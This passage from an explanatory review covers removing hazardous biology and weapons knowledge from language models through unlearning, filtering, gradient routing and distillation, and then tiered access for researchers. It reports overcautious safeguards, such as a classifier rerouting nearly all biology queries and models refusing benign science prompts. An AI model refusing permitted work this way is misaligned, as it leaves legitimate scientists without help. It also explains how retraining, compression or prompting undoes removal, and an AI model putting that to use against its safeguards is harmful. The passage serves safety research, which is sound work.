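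*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment, describing its method as robust and almost irreversible. In one test, accuracy on the target material fell to 0%, while accuracy on the material to keep fell only from 60.1% to 56.0%. With RMU, target accuracy fell no lower than 12%. But making a model forget particular answers is easier than removing part of a science whose facts support one another.

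Removing hazardous knowledge is also harder in virology than in a family tree because nobody has a complete list of the facts that support a hazardous conclusion, or exact rules for combining them. Some of those facts would be ones that vaccine researchers use every day, so the loss to science could be large even if only a few facts had to be removed.

### What the impossibility results assume

The closest thing to a proof of the trade-off concerns models that generate images. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, studied the removal of a concept such as "horse" from a model that should still draw donkeys. They prove that

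γ ≥ κ × (1 − ε) / L

Here κ is the share of the target's region of internal activity that overlaps with other concepts, from 0 to 1. ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, and γ is the most that the model's activity on other prompts may shift on average. L is the fastest rate at which the chance of drawing a concept can change as the activity shifts. If there is any overlap, removal (ε = 0) and preservation (γ = 0) cannot both be perfect, and doubling the overlap doubles the minimum shift.

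The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its internal activity, so L is finite.
- Removing the target requires moving the activity of every prompt that falls in the target's region by at least a fixed amount.
- A further regularity condition connects the overlapping share of the target's region to the share of benign prompts affected.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about moving every prompt. That assumption implies that removal will disturb any donkey prompt that produces activity in the horse region. A method that distinguished the two animals in another layer might avoid this. Wang and colleagues found that the assumption held for six existing methods, but this doesn't rule out a better one.

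Their experiments do fit the prediction. None of 13 methods suppressed the target in more than 90% of images while preserving more than 80% of related concepts. The most aggressive, STEREO, suppressed the target in 99.8% of images but preserved only 18% of related concepts. It preserved fewer where the overlap was greater, with 32% preserved for "castle" (κ = 0.27) and 2% for "dog" (κ = 0.89).

This is weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge in language models, because Wang and colleagues tested only object concepts and measured resistance to indirect prompts, not to retraining. The overlap also varies between networks. For "castle" it was 0.27 in one image model and 0.72 in another, so a developer may be able to lower it through training, as gradient routing tries to do.

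Two other impossibility results sound relevant but are about a different goal, making an unlearned model match one retrained without the forget set:

- *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) considers methods that see only the trained model and the forget set. Different training collections can produce almost the same model, yet lead to very different models after retraining without the forget set. The method can't tell which collection it started from, so it can't reliably reach the right result. The proof fails if the model has memorised its training data, because the method could then recover the rest of the collection.
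- *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves its theorem for linear models with more weights than training examples. If two such models learn the same data in a different order, gradient ascent on the same forget set drives them further apart. A method that ignores the order of training therefore can't reliably reach the retrained model.

Neither result rules out narrow and robust removal. A developer removing weapons knowledge doesn't need to reproduce any particular retrained model, and most methods also use a retain set.

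Sadhu and colleagues derive a limit that applies directly to language models, but for compression instead of retraining. Developers often compress a finished model by rounding its weights to 4 bits each. If unlearning may raise the loss on the retain set by at most ε, and it spreads its changes over n weights, then

largest change per weight ≤ √(2ε / (n × F))

where F is the average sensitivity of that loss to a single weight. For Llama 3.1 8B, with ε = 0.02 and F assumed to be about 1, the limit is 0.0000022. The rounding step is 0.00084, about 380 times larger, so rounding erases most of the changes and some of the knowledge returns. When Sadhu and colleagues pushed some methods harder in biology, MMLU fell to between 20% and 30%.

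The calculation is sensitive to the assumed value of F. If F were about 140,000 times smaller, the limit would be as large as the rounding step. But Sadhu and colleagues also measured the changes that existing methods made, and these were 47 to 828 times smaller than the step. The limit still allows larger changes to fewer weights. Their method, MANSU, enlarges any change that compression would otherwise erase, and the model's WMDP biology score fell by another 4 points after compression instead of recovering. Deliberate retraining is a much harder test than compression, though.

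### Distillation after unlearning

The Korean experiment suggests a way to make unlearning robust. If suppressed knowledge survives in a model's weights but not in its outputs, a developer can train a new network on those outputs and discard the original. This is distillation, which companies already use to make smaller, cheaper models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* applied it after three unlearning methods, and the new models relearned the targeted knowledge much more slowly. Some came close to a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

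Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it, a method they call UNDO:

1. Unlearn the target with an ordinary method.
2. Shrink all the weights and mix in random noise. The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 (no damage) towards 1 (close to a fresh start).
3. Train the damaged model to reproduce the outputs of the unlearned one.

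A higher α made the result more robust, but repairing the model took more computation. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as training on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

Distillation makes unlearning last without making it more selective. The new network copies the unlearned model's outputs, including its mistakes about adjacent subjects. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for another method. Distillation also worked less well after RMU. If unlearning damaged a model's knowledge of ordinary virology, distillation would probably make that damage permanent too.

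The clearest successes also involved targets that are easy to separate, such as Korean and English. On WMDP, using the 2-billion-weight model Gemma 2, UNDO again slowed relearning, but the model's average MMLU score was 4.88% lower. Other methods had a similar trade-off on WMDP. The researchers suspect they trained too little, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A developer with more data and computing power might do better, but nobody has shown that distillation can preserve benign virology knowledge while keeping hazardous virology out.

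### What a model can read or work out

Removal limits what a model knows, but a user can put the missing information in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that this would defeat even perfect unlearning, because a model that can learn from its context can behave as if the knowledge had never been removed. A developer would still have to screen the model's inputs and outputs. The same limit applies to training-data filtering and gradient routing, because they also deliberately leave general reading and reasoning intact.

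O'Brien and colleagues found one partial defence, circuit breaking. Their filtered models could use a biology abstract in the prompt, but models treated with circuit breaking often failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking protects against misuse by making the model worse at reading biology, which would also frustrate a scientist who wants help with a paper. No model they tested withstood retraining combined with text supplied in the prompt.

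The limit matters less when the user has no source for the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone who can find the text with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That argument is more convincing for a simple fact than for a technical paper that a novice couldn't understand without help.

A capable model may also work out a missing fact without being told it. *Connecting the Dots* showed that models can sometimes infer censored information from hints scattered through their training data. Removing those hints too could remove much of the surrounding science. Rathi and Radford add that a filtered model would have to reason at length about the subject, which would give a monitoring system more chances to detect that reasoning. But this helps only while the developer controls the model.

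## Whether separation gets harder as models grow

Production models are far larger than the models in most removal experiments, so those results are useful to a developer only if they hold at larger sizes. Removal might get easier with size, because as a model grows, more of its improvement on virology papers may come from learning virology rather than general language, and withholding those papers would then hurt its performance on them more. But removal could also get harder, because larger models learn more from each example. They might acquire dangerous knowledge from the few hazardous texts that a filter misses, and infer the rest from harmless ones.

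### How far filtering sets a model back

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, filtering out medicine and keeping biology. They express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which takes three steps to calculate:

1. Train a series of ordinary models on unfiltered data, and plot each one's loss on medical papers against the computation used to train it.
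2. Measure a filtered model's loss on the same papers, and read off the plot how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach that loss.
3. Divide the computation that went into the filtered model by this amount:

slowdown = C_filtered / C_ordinary

The slowdown grew with model size for both methods, reaching more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering at the largest size.

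These numbers can be converted to model sizes. When developers increase the training text in proportion to the number of weights, as is usual in such experiments, computation grows with the square of model size. The largest document-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million weights (1.8 billion divided by √30), and the largest token-filtered model did about as well as one with 22 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million weights, so the figure of 7,000 probably comes from extrapolating beyond the measured range.

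Loss may also exaggerate the benefit of token filtering. A model that is not trained to predict medical words gives them very low probabilities, however much medical knowledge it has. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss favours one of their two token methods for this reason, and added question-answering tests as a fairer check. But only their largest models could do those tests, so the trend with model size is based on loss alone.

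They also chart the loss on biology papers, but don't give a biology slowdown to compare with the 7,000 for medicine. The closest figure is the slight drop in biology scores at the largest size. Without a biology slowdown at each size, it is hard to tell whether filtering becomes more selective as models grow or just more powerful.

Another of their experiments suggests that size does help protect benign knowledge. They varied how much text the token filter removed, using models with up to 521 million weights. Stricter filtering made every model worse at everything, but in large enough models it also improved the trade-off between losing medicine and keeping other subjects. Rathi and Radford think this is because a strict filter removes nearly all the target text but leaves some of the benign text, and a large model can learn a lot from what is left. This effect should protect textbook biology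 better than specialised virology.

Larger filtered models were also better at recognising the removed subject. Small token-filtered models were worse than ordinary ones at telling medical words from other words, but the difference shrank as the models grew. A filtered model has to recognise questions about the removed subject if developers want it to refuse them.

The retraining results were less encouraging, because larger models recovered their medical knowledge with a smaller share of the computation used in their original training. This share fell most steeply for RMU, so filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size. However, the largest model's original training took nearly 900 times as much computation as the smallest's, so an attacker could still need more computation to retrain the larger model.

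### Leakage and removable modules

Selective Gradient Masking, which confines a subject to a reserved part of the network, also worked better in larger models. Shilov and colleagues measured its leakage, the share of the unlabelled target text (here Spanish) that in effect trains the rest of the network, in models with 8 to 64 million weights. Leakage fell as models grew, whatever share of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and in the largest model it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% was unlabelled. The improvement didn't come from reserving more of the network, because the reserved part had the same number of attention heads and hidden units in every model and so took up a smaller share of the larger ones.

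A larger model can have a lower leakage rate and still leak more knowledge, because larger models are also trained on more text. The 64-million-weight model was trained on roughly eight times as much text as the smallest one. Unless the leakage rate fell by at least the same factor, the total amount of Spanish that leaked into the rest of the network rose.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM, which puts knowledge of each field in a removable module, at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They compared each model with an ordinary one of the same size by compute ratio, where 1 means equal performance. As the models grew, the ratio stayed near 1 for general text but fell for the removed fields. Separately filtered models showed almost the same trend. Anthropic describes the result as a widening gap between "module on" and "module off".

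Their tentative explanation is that a small model's progress in any field comes mostly from learning general language, which it can pick up from other text. A larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its progress on nuclear physics papers comes from learning nuclear physics. If this is right, experiments on small models understate how much knowledge the filtering removes.

These ratios aren't comparable with the slowdowns for medicine because Roland and colleagues compare a model with earlier stages of a single training run, while Rathi and Radford compare a model with a series of smaller ones.

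The GRAM trend is also least certain at the largest sizes, where the researchers trained only one model of each kind. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the field it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues attribute this to their training settings. It would exaggerate the gap between "on" and "off" at that size. The experiment kept virology and removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, so it doesn't measure how removing virology changes with model size.

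Anthropic adds that getting around the protection became relatively harder and more expensive as the models grew. The design of the test explains at least some of this. At every size, the researchers retrained the model on about 500,000 tokens from each removed field. That was about 22% of the text in the field that an ordinary model with 50 million weights was trained on, but only 0.2% for one with 5 billion weights. A real attacker could collect more text for a larger model. Rathi and Radford instead continued retraining until the model matched an ordinary one, which may be why they found that larger models needed proportionally less retraining.

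Adding more modules caused only modest problems. Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 in a small model trained on children's stories. Performance on general stories and on the topics they kept hardly changed, but the model became slightly better at predicting text on the topics they removed.

### Learning from what the filter leaves behind

Separation may instead get harder as models grow, because filters miss some hazardous texts. Shilov and colleagues cite work by Souly and colleagues (2025) on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants texts in the training data to change a model's behaviour. The number of planted texts needed stayed roughly constant as models grew, although the larger models were trained on far more text. If hazardous knowledge works the same way, filters have to become more accurate as training collections grow. For example, a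 filter that catches 98% of 10,000 hazardous documents misses 200. With 100,000 hazardous documents, it would have to catch 99.8% to miss only 200.

But an attacker designs poisoned texts to teach a particular behaviour, which is probably much easier to learn than a technical field. A few stray virology papers might teach a model some isolated facts without making it competent in the laboratory. The comparison is more worrying if the danger lies in a few details rather than in broad expertise.

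Rathi and Radford warn that the benefits of filtering could shrink again beyond some model size, if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from a handful of examples the filter missed. They also expect labelling to get harder. They used Claude models to label text for much smaller models, but a company training its most capable model has no stronger model to do the labelling. They found a partial remedy for token filters, which is to train a larger classifier on a weaker one's labels. The larger classifier became more accurate than the weaker one, but the same approach failed for classifiers that judge whole documents.

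A model might also infer facts that no remaining document states. *Connecting the Dots* showed that a model could identify Paris from its distances to other cities. The paper also includes some evidence that this ability grows. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both, which included identifying cities and working out a coin's bias from individual flips.

The training conditions made these tasks easier, though. GPT-3.5 was trained on about 5,000 statements about each unnamed city, and the researchers used up to 32,000 examples for another task. The training text also covered only the task. Hints about a hazardous method would be far rarer and scattered among papers on other subjects. The comparison also includes only two models, both now old, which may differ in more than size.

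*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a model's related ability to use facts from earlier in its training to interpret examples it sees later. It also discusses experiments in which models learned more from sources that their other training text implied were reliable. A model might therefore learn more from a claim in a journal article that a filter missed than from the same claim on an internet forum.

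None of these experiments involved a real hazard. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say it is an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from data that a filter has classified as harmless. It is also unclear, they say, whether larger models will need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example.

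A model with search tools may be able to look up the missing facts without having learned or inferred them. Jerry Wei of Anthropic expected filtering to become less effective for this reason, and Rathi and Radford raise the same possibility. The problem would get worse as models improve at reading and reasoning, because they could do more with the papers they find.

In an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, one reader asked whether removal would still be useful once models could learn continually and re-derive the missing knowledge. Someone replied that it would, partly because a model without virology knowledge might have to read millions of tokens on the subject before it could help, which takes computation.

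### Falling further behind while still improving

Filtering can have a larger effect on larger models even as those models become more dangerous, because the scaling experiments measure the effect relative to ordinary models of the same size. Roland and colleagues make this point in their blog post on GRAM. On the removed fields, larger models fell further behind their ordinary counterparts but still did better than smaller models.

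A simple calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose loss on the target subject falls with training computation C as follows, where a and b are constants:

ordinary model: loss = a × C^(−α)

filtered model: loss = b × C^(−β)

Filtering makes β smaller than α, so the filtered model improves more slowly. Setting the two losses equal shows that an ordinary model would need computation proportional to C^(β/α) to match the filtered one, so the slowdown grows in proportion to C^(1 − β/α).

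If β is half of α, for example, a hundredfold increase in computation makes the slowdown ten times as large. The filtered model then matches an ordinary model trained with ten times as much computation as the one it matched before. It has therefore learned more about the removed subject, even though it has fallen further behind an unfiltered model trained with the same computation.

A developer who wants to offer a stronger version to vetted scientists and a weaker one to the public can use the relative gap to see how much the two versions differ. But an attacker cares only whether the public version is good enough to help. If helping takes a fixed level of ability, a larger filtered model could reach that level even though filtering has become more effective by the relative measure.

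The evidence that separation improves comes mainly from how well small models predict text without looking anything up, but the worry about tools concerns capable agents that search, read and carry out long tasks. A model could be very poor at predicting virology papers from memory and still be able to follow one it has just found.

### How far the experiments are from frontier models

Leading companies mostly don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so it is easier to compare models by how much text they were trained on. Reflection AI trained Beam, an open model, on 23.8 trillion tokens. The table compares that figure with the number of training tokens for the largest model in each experiment. O'Brien and colleagues tested document filtering at only one model size, so the table uses that one.

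| Experiment | Largest model | Training text | Beam's text compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, leakage | 64 million weights | 1.2 billion tokens | 20,000 times as much |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion weights | About 36 billion tokens | 660 times as much |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion weights | About 100 billion tokens | 240 times as much |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | 550 billion tokens | 43 times as much |

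The 36 billion token figure is an estimate based on the usual rule of about 20 tokens per weight. Shilov and colleagues describe their models as orders of magnitude smaller than frontier systems, and Roland and colleagues say they have not checked whether their trends continue at frontier scale.

One result from a much larger model is discouraging. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues (2025) found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose larger version has about 120 billion weights. This could mean that filtering stops working at larger sizes, or that this particular filter was poor. Casper and colleagues think the evidence so far favours filtering whole scientific fields over niche topics, and the breadth of what is filtered could matter as much as model size.

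The effect of discarding harmless text on a model's performance may also change with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text rather than hazardous text, and found that language models can do best with no filtering. It also cites earlier work in which less aggressive filtering was best when a lot of computation was available. If large models can learn something useful even from poor text, a broad hazard filter could reduce their performance more than small experiments suggest, especially when good training text is scarce.

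Developers can't settle these questions cheaply by testing a filter on their largest model. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and that fixing it could mean retraining the model from scratch.

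## The cost to legitimate researchers and access by tier

Collateral damage mostly affects people whose legitimate work resembles weapons work. Virologists and vaccine developers are one example, because making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Toxicologists and drug designers study poisons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Doctors and biology teachers also have to explain how pathogens and poisons harm the body. Network defenders look for the same flaws as attackers, so Li and colleagues warn that unlearning may harm defenders as much as attackers.

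Legitimate researchers can lose a model's help because the knowledge is missing from its weights, or because a safeguard blocks an answer the model could give. A company can loosen a safeguard within weeks or lift it for one customer, but restoring missing knowledge takes more training. Users can usually tell when a model has refused, but missing knowledge is harder to notice because the model may give a confident wrong answer, as the filtered model did when it described bone cysts as bacteria.

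### What refusals have cost

Most of the documented problems for legitimate researchers using commercial models come from blocked answers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries. A classifier detected these queries, and the system sent them to Opus 5, which is weaker at biology. Anthropic warned at launch that this would frustrate some users, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers reacted angrily. Anthropic defended the decision by saying that a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

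In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which reduced the number of rerouted biology queries by about 85% in its tests. It checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. If it did, most of the original rerouting was unnecessary. The figure doesn't measure how many scientists were affected or how much work they lost.

The update mainly helped people with questions about symptoms, lab results, coursework and clinical care. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI also acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims.

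Tests also show that refusals hinder benign science. In the BioTIER tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to answer almost a quarter of the benign prompts. Marshall and colleagues cite OR-Bench, which tested 32 language models and found that those that blocked more harmful prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's later BioTIER results showed that this trade-off isn't inevitable.

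Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2, which is for the public, and Mythos 5.2, which is for vetted organisations, as the same underlying model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the 0.7-point gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The loss could be much larger for a virologist, whose questions trigger the safeguards far more often.

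A rerouted question may still get a useful answer. In a protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the less capable Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A protein designer rerouted to Opus 5.5 might therefore lose little if its safeguards didn't block the request.

Nobody has published comparable figures for knowledge missing from a commercial model. The evidence comes from research models, such as those that lost most of their virology scores after unlearning. Those scores show what knowledge is missing, but no published study has measured how much longer a vaccine team takes or how many more mistakes it makes when using such a model.

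### Ways to build a fuller version

Tiered access could reduce these losses. Li and colleagues propose serving an unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. The developer already has the original, so the only extra work is the unlearning.

This arrangement also makes it matter less that retraining can undo unlearning, because users can't freely change the weights of a model hosted on the developer's servers. Some companies let customers train a hosted model further on their own data, which could bring back the removed knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that the developer apply unlearning after that training, before anyone uses the model.

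Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* work on filtering, has suggested branching, in which the developer trains a model on filtered data, copies it, and trains the copy on the removed material. The extra computation depends on how much the filter removed. The blocklist in O'Brien's experiments removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. If these were of average length, a single pass through them would take roughly 8% as much computation as training on the whole collection. One pass might not be enough, because the resistance that slows an attacker's retraining also slows the developer's. But the developer has all the removed text and far more computing power than most attackers.

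A developer could also leave the model filtered and let trusted users search a restricted database of the removed papers. This needs no extra training, because filtered models can still make good use of a paper placed in the prompt. The developer could record which papers each user retrieved. The database would probably help more with looking up a fact than with diagnosing a failed experiment, where the relevant experience may be spread over thousands of papers or absent from all of them.

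Gradient routing would avoid both a second round of training and a separate database, because the developer would only have to switch modules on or off for each group of users. However, Anthropic isn't sure it will ever use GRAM in a production model.

The designs also differ in what a thief would get:

| Design | Extra training | Theft of the public version | Theft of the fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|
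| Unlearned model and original | Little | A little retraining restores much of the knowledge | Exposes everything |
| Filtered model and retrained copy | Moderate | The thief needs hazardous text and much more retraining | Exposes everything |
| Filtered model and restricted database | None | As for the retrained copy | Exposes the removed papers only if the thief also takes the database |
| Removable modules | One run covers all versions | Similar to a filtered model, if the modules are absent | Exposes every module in the stolen copy |

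The entry for removable modules depends on where the developer keeps them. A module that is switched off is still in the weights, so someone who stole the weights could switch it on. Storing the modules on separate, better-protected servers would prevent this, but the servers for trusted users would still need them.

### The programmes OpenAI and Anthropic run now

Current programmes mostly change a model's safeguards and leave its knowledge intact. Since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share a model, someone who stole the weights behind the public product would have everything that vetted scientists can use.

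OpenAI has two main access routes. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's general models, and the other route covers GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes the model's April launch for US business customers, with Amgen and Moderna among the first users. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

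| Programme | Who qualifies | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose research purpose fits their institutional mission | General models for approved biology work |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, good governance and secure systems | A specialised life-science model |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Selected developers and government partners | GPT-Rosalind for biodefence projects |
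| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life-science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards |

OpenAI's terms for its general models give the most detail about vetting. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for the organisation, and describe the intended work. The customer may use the programme only for the activities approved in its application. Permitted activities include vaccine development, clinical work, biosafety and supervised teaching. The customer must also confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

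Much of OpenAI's vetting relies on the applicant's own statements, although the company can ask for documents before and after approval. The limits on use are also contractual. For example, an approved vaccine laboratory promises not to ask about unrelated work, but the terms don't describe a technical barrier to doing so. BioTIER could support finer control because it labels each prompt by theme and by whether it concerns a pathogen on official control lists. A developer could use similar labels to unlock the methods a laboratory needs and leave others blocked. Marshall and colleagues would keep the most dangerous tier closed even to ordinary scientists, and open it only to specially vetted biosecurity experts who test what a model can still do after removal.

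Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. This could be a problem for a drug company with confidential results. Anthropic is developing a system that would run the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

Google appears to have judged the risk of its earlier models differently. Marshall and colleagues report that Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, although Gemini 3 Pro had reached the lower threshold that triggers an alert. Google DeepMind still added precautions to both models.

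None of this would restore knowledge that a company had filtered out before training, as OpenAI did with some weapons-related material for GPT-4o.

### Who is left out

One objection to vetting is that it favours large institutions in rich countries. The launch of GPT-Rosalind supports this, since scientists outside the United States had to wait about five months just to become eligible. A pharmaceutical company already has lawyers, background checks and a security team, but a small university laboratory may not. OpenAI's terms also make customers, apart from some government bodies, cover third-party claims when someone breaks the rules using their access. This liability is a much greater risk for a small institute than for Moderna.

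Governments can restrict access too. According to Anthropic's notices, Mythos 5 was unavailable for a period, and the company then restored access for a set of US organisations with the US government's approval. A foreign laboratory could pass every scientific check and still have to wait for a decision on export controls.

The companies have partly addressed the problem of cost. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers vetted developers and government partners access for projects that include early-warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI pays for it. Anthropic has a plan for academic and non-profit laboratories, and any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. But when Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* appeared in August 2026,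 it kept biologists and chemists on the less capable Opus-class models, and cheaper access doesn't help them much if the best model still won't answer their questions.

Independent researchers have a harder time getting access because the biology programmes mostly vet organisations. A retired virologist or a member of a community laboratory may have no institution to vouch for them or supervise their work. A reasonable argument for this restriction is that a university can investigate misconduct and dismiss someone, while an AI company dealing with a lone user could only close the account. Independent researchers can still use the public models, and OpenAI's free plugin connects those models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

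Companies can offer tiered access to individuals. In cybersecurity, one of the three access tiers in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* is open to people on individual plans. A similar system for biology might unlock general virology methods for someone with a verified identity and a publication record, and reserve the most sensitive topics for supervised institutions. The argument for stricter rules in biology is that a single mistake could have much worse consequences.

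Another objection is that insiders may misuse their access. Vetted users are mostly experts, and an expert who lacks only one detail may gain more from a model than a novice would. Checking credentials doesn't solve this, because a malicious virologist has genuine ones, so companies also have to watch how people use a model. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic cut off a group of researchers who had hidden their location and purpose, though the company didn't know whether they wanted to build a weapon.

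OpenAI's requirements for access reviews and a named overseer address this risk more directly than an identity check does. They would work best against careless sharing or obvious misuse. An insider whose questions all fit the approved project would be much harder to detect. Still, tiered access leaves far fewer people to monitor than giving everyone the fuller version would, and a company can withdraw access as soon as it sees a problem.

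### Why tiers fail for downloadable models

All these controls depend on the developer running the model. Once people can download the weights, the developer can't see their questions, keep records or withdraw access. Checking users before the download would help only until one of them shared a copy. The developer has to delete any hazardous module from the file before releasing it, since anyone could turn a disabled one back on.

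Developers of open-weight models therefore have to rely much more on removal, and the removal has to withstand retraining. This favours filtering and gradient routing, though imperfect, over unlearning alone, which may still be adequate for the public tier of a hosted model.

A developer can combine the two approaches by releasing a filtered model for anyone to download and hosting a fuller one for vetted scientists. Branching and removable modules both suit this arrangement. The vetted scientists would lose some of the benefits of open weights, such as running the fuller model on their own computers, which they often want to do to protect unpublished data.

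If a laboratory finds that a filtered model is poor at ordinary virology, open weights also let it train the model further on virology papers without asking the developer's permission, which it can't do with a hosted model. An attacker can use the same access to restore dangerous knowledge, but the laboratory's task is easier because benign papers are easier to obtain and the laboratory doesn't need to hide its work.

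Open models can also weaken the protection that hosted tiers provide. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, did about as well on the Virology Capabilities Test as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though on a different set of questions. A user whose question is blocked on a hosted model may therefore sometimes just ask an open one. Marshall and colleagues also warn that someone could gather dangerous information piece by piece from models with different refusal rules, and they want developers to adopt a common minimum standard. Anthropic restricts Fable 5 on the grounds that the model could give an attacker abilities unavailable anywhere else, an argument that holds only while Anthropic's models stay well ahead of open ones in biology.
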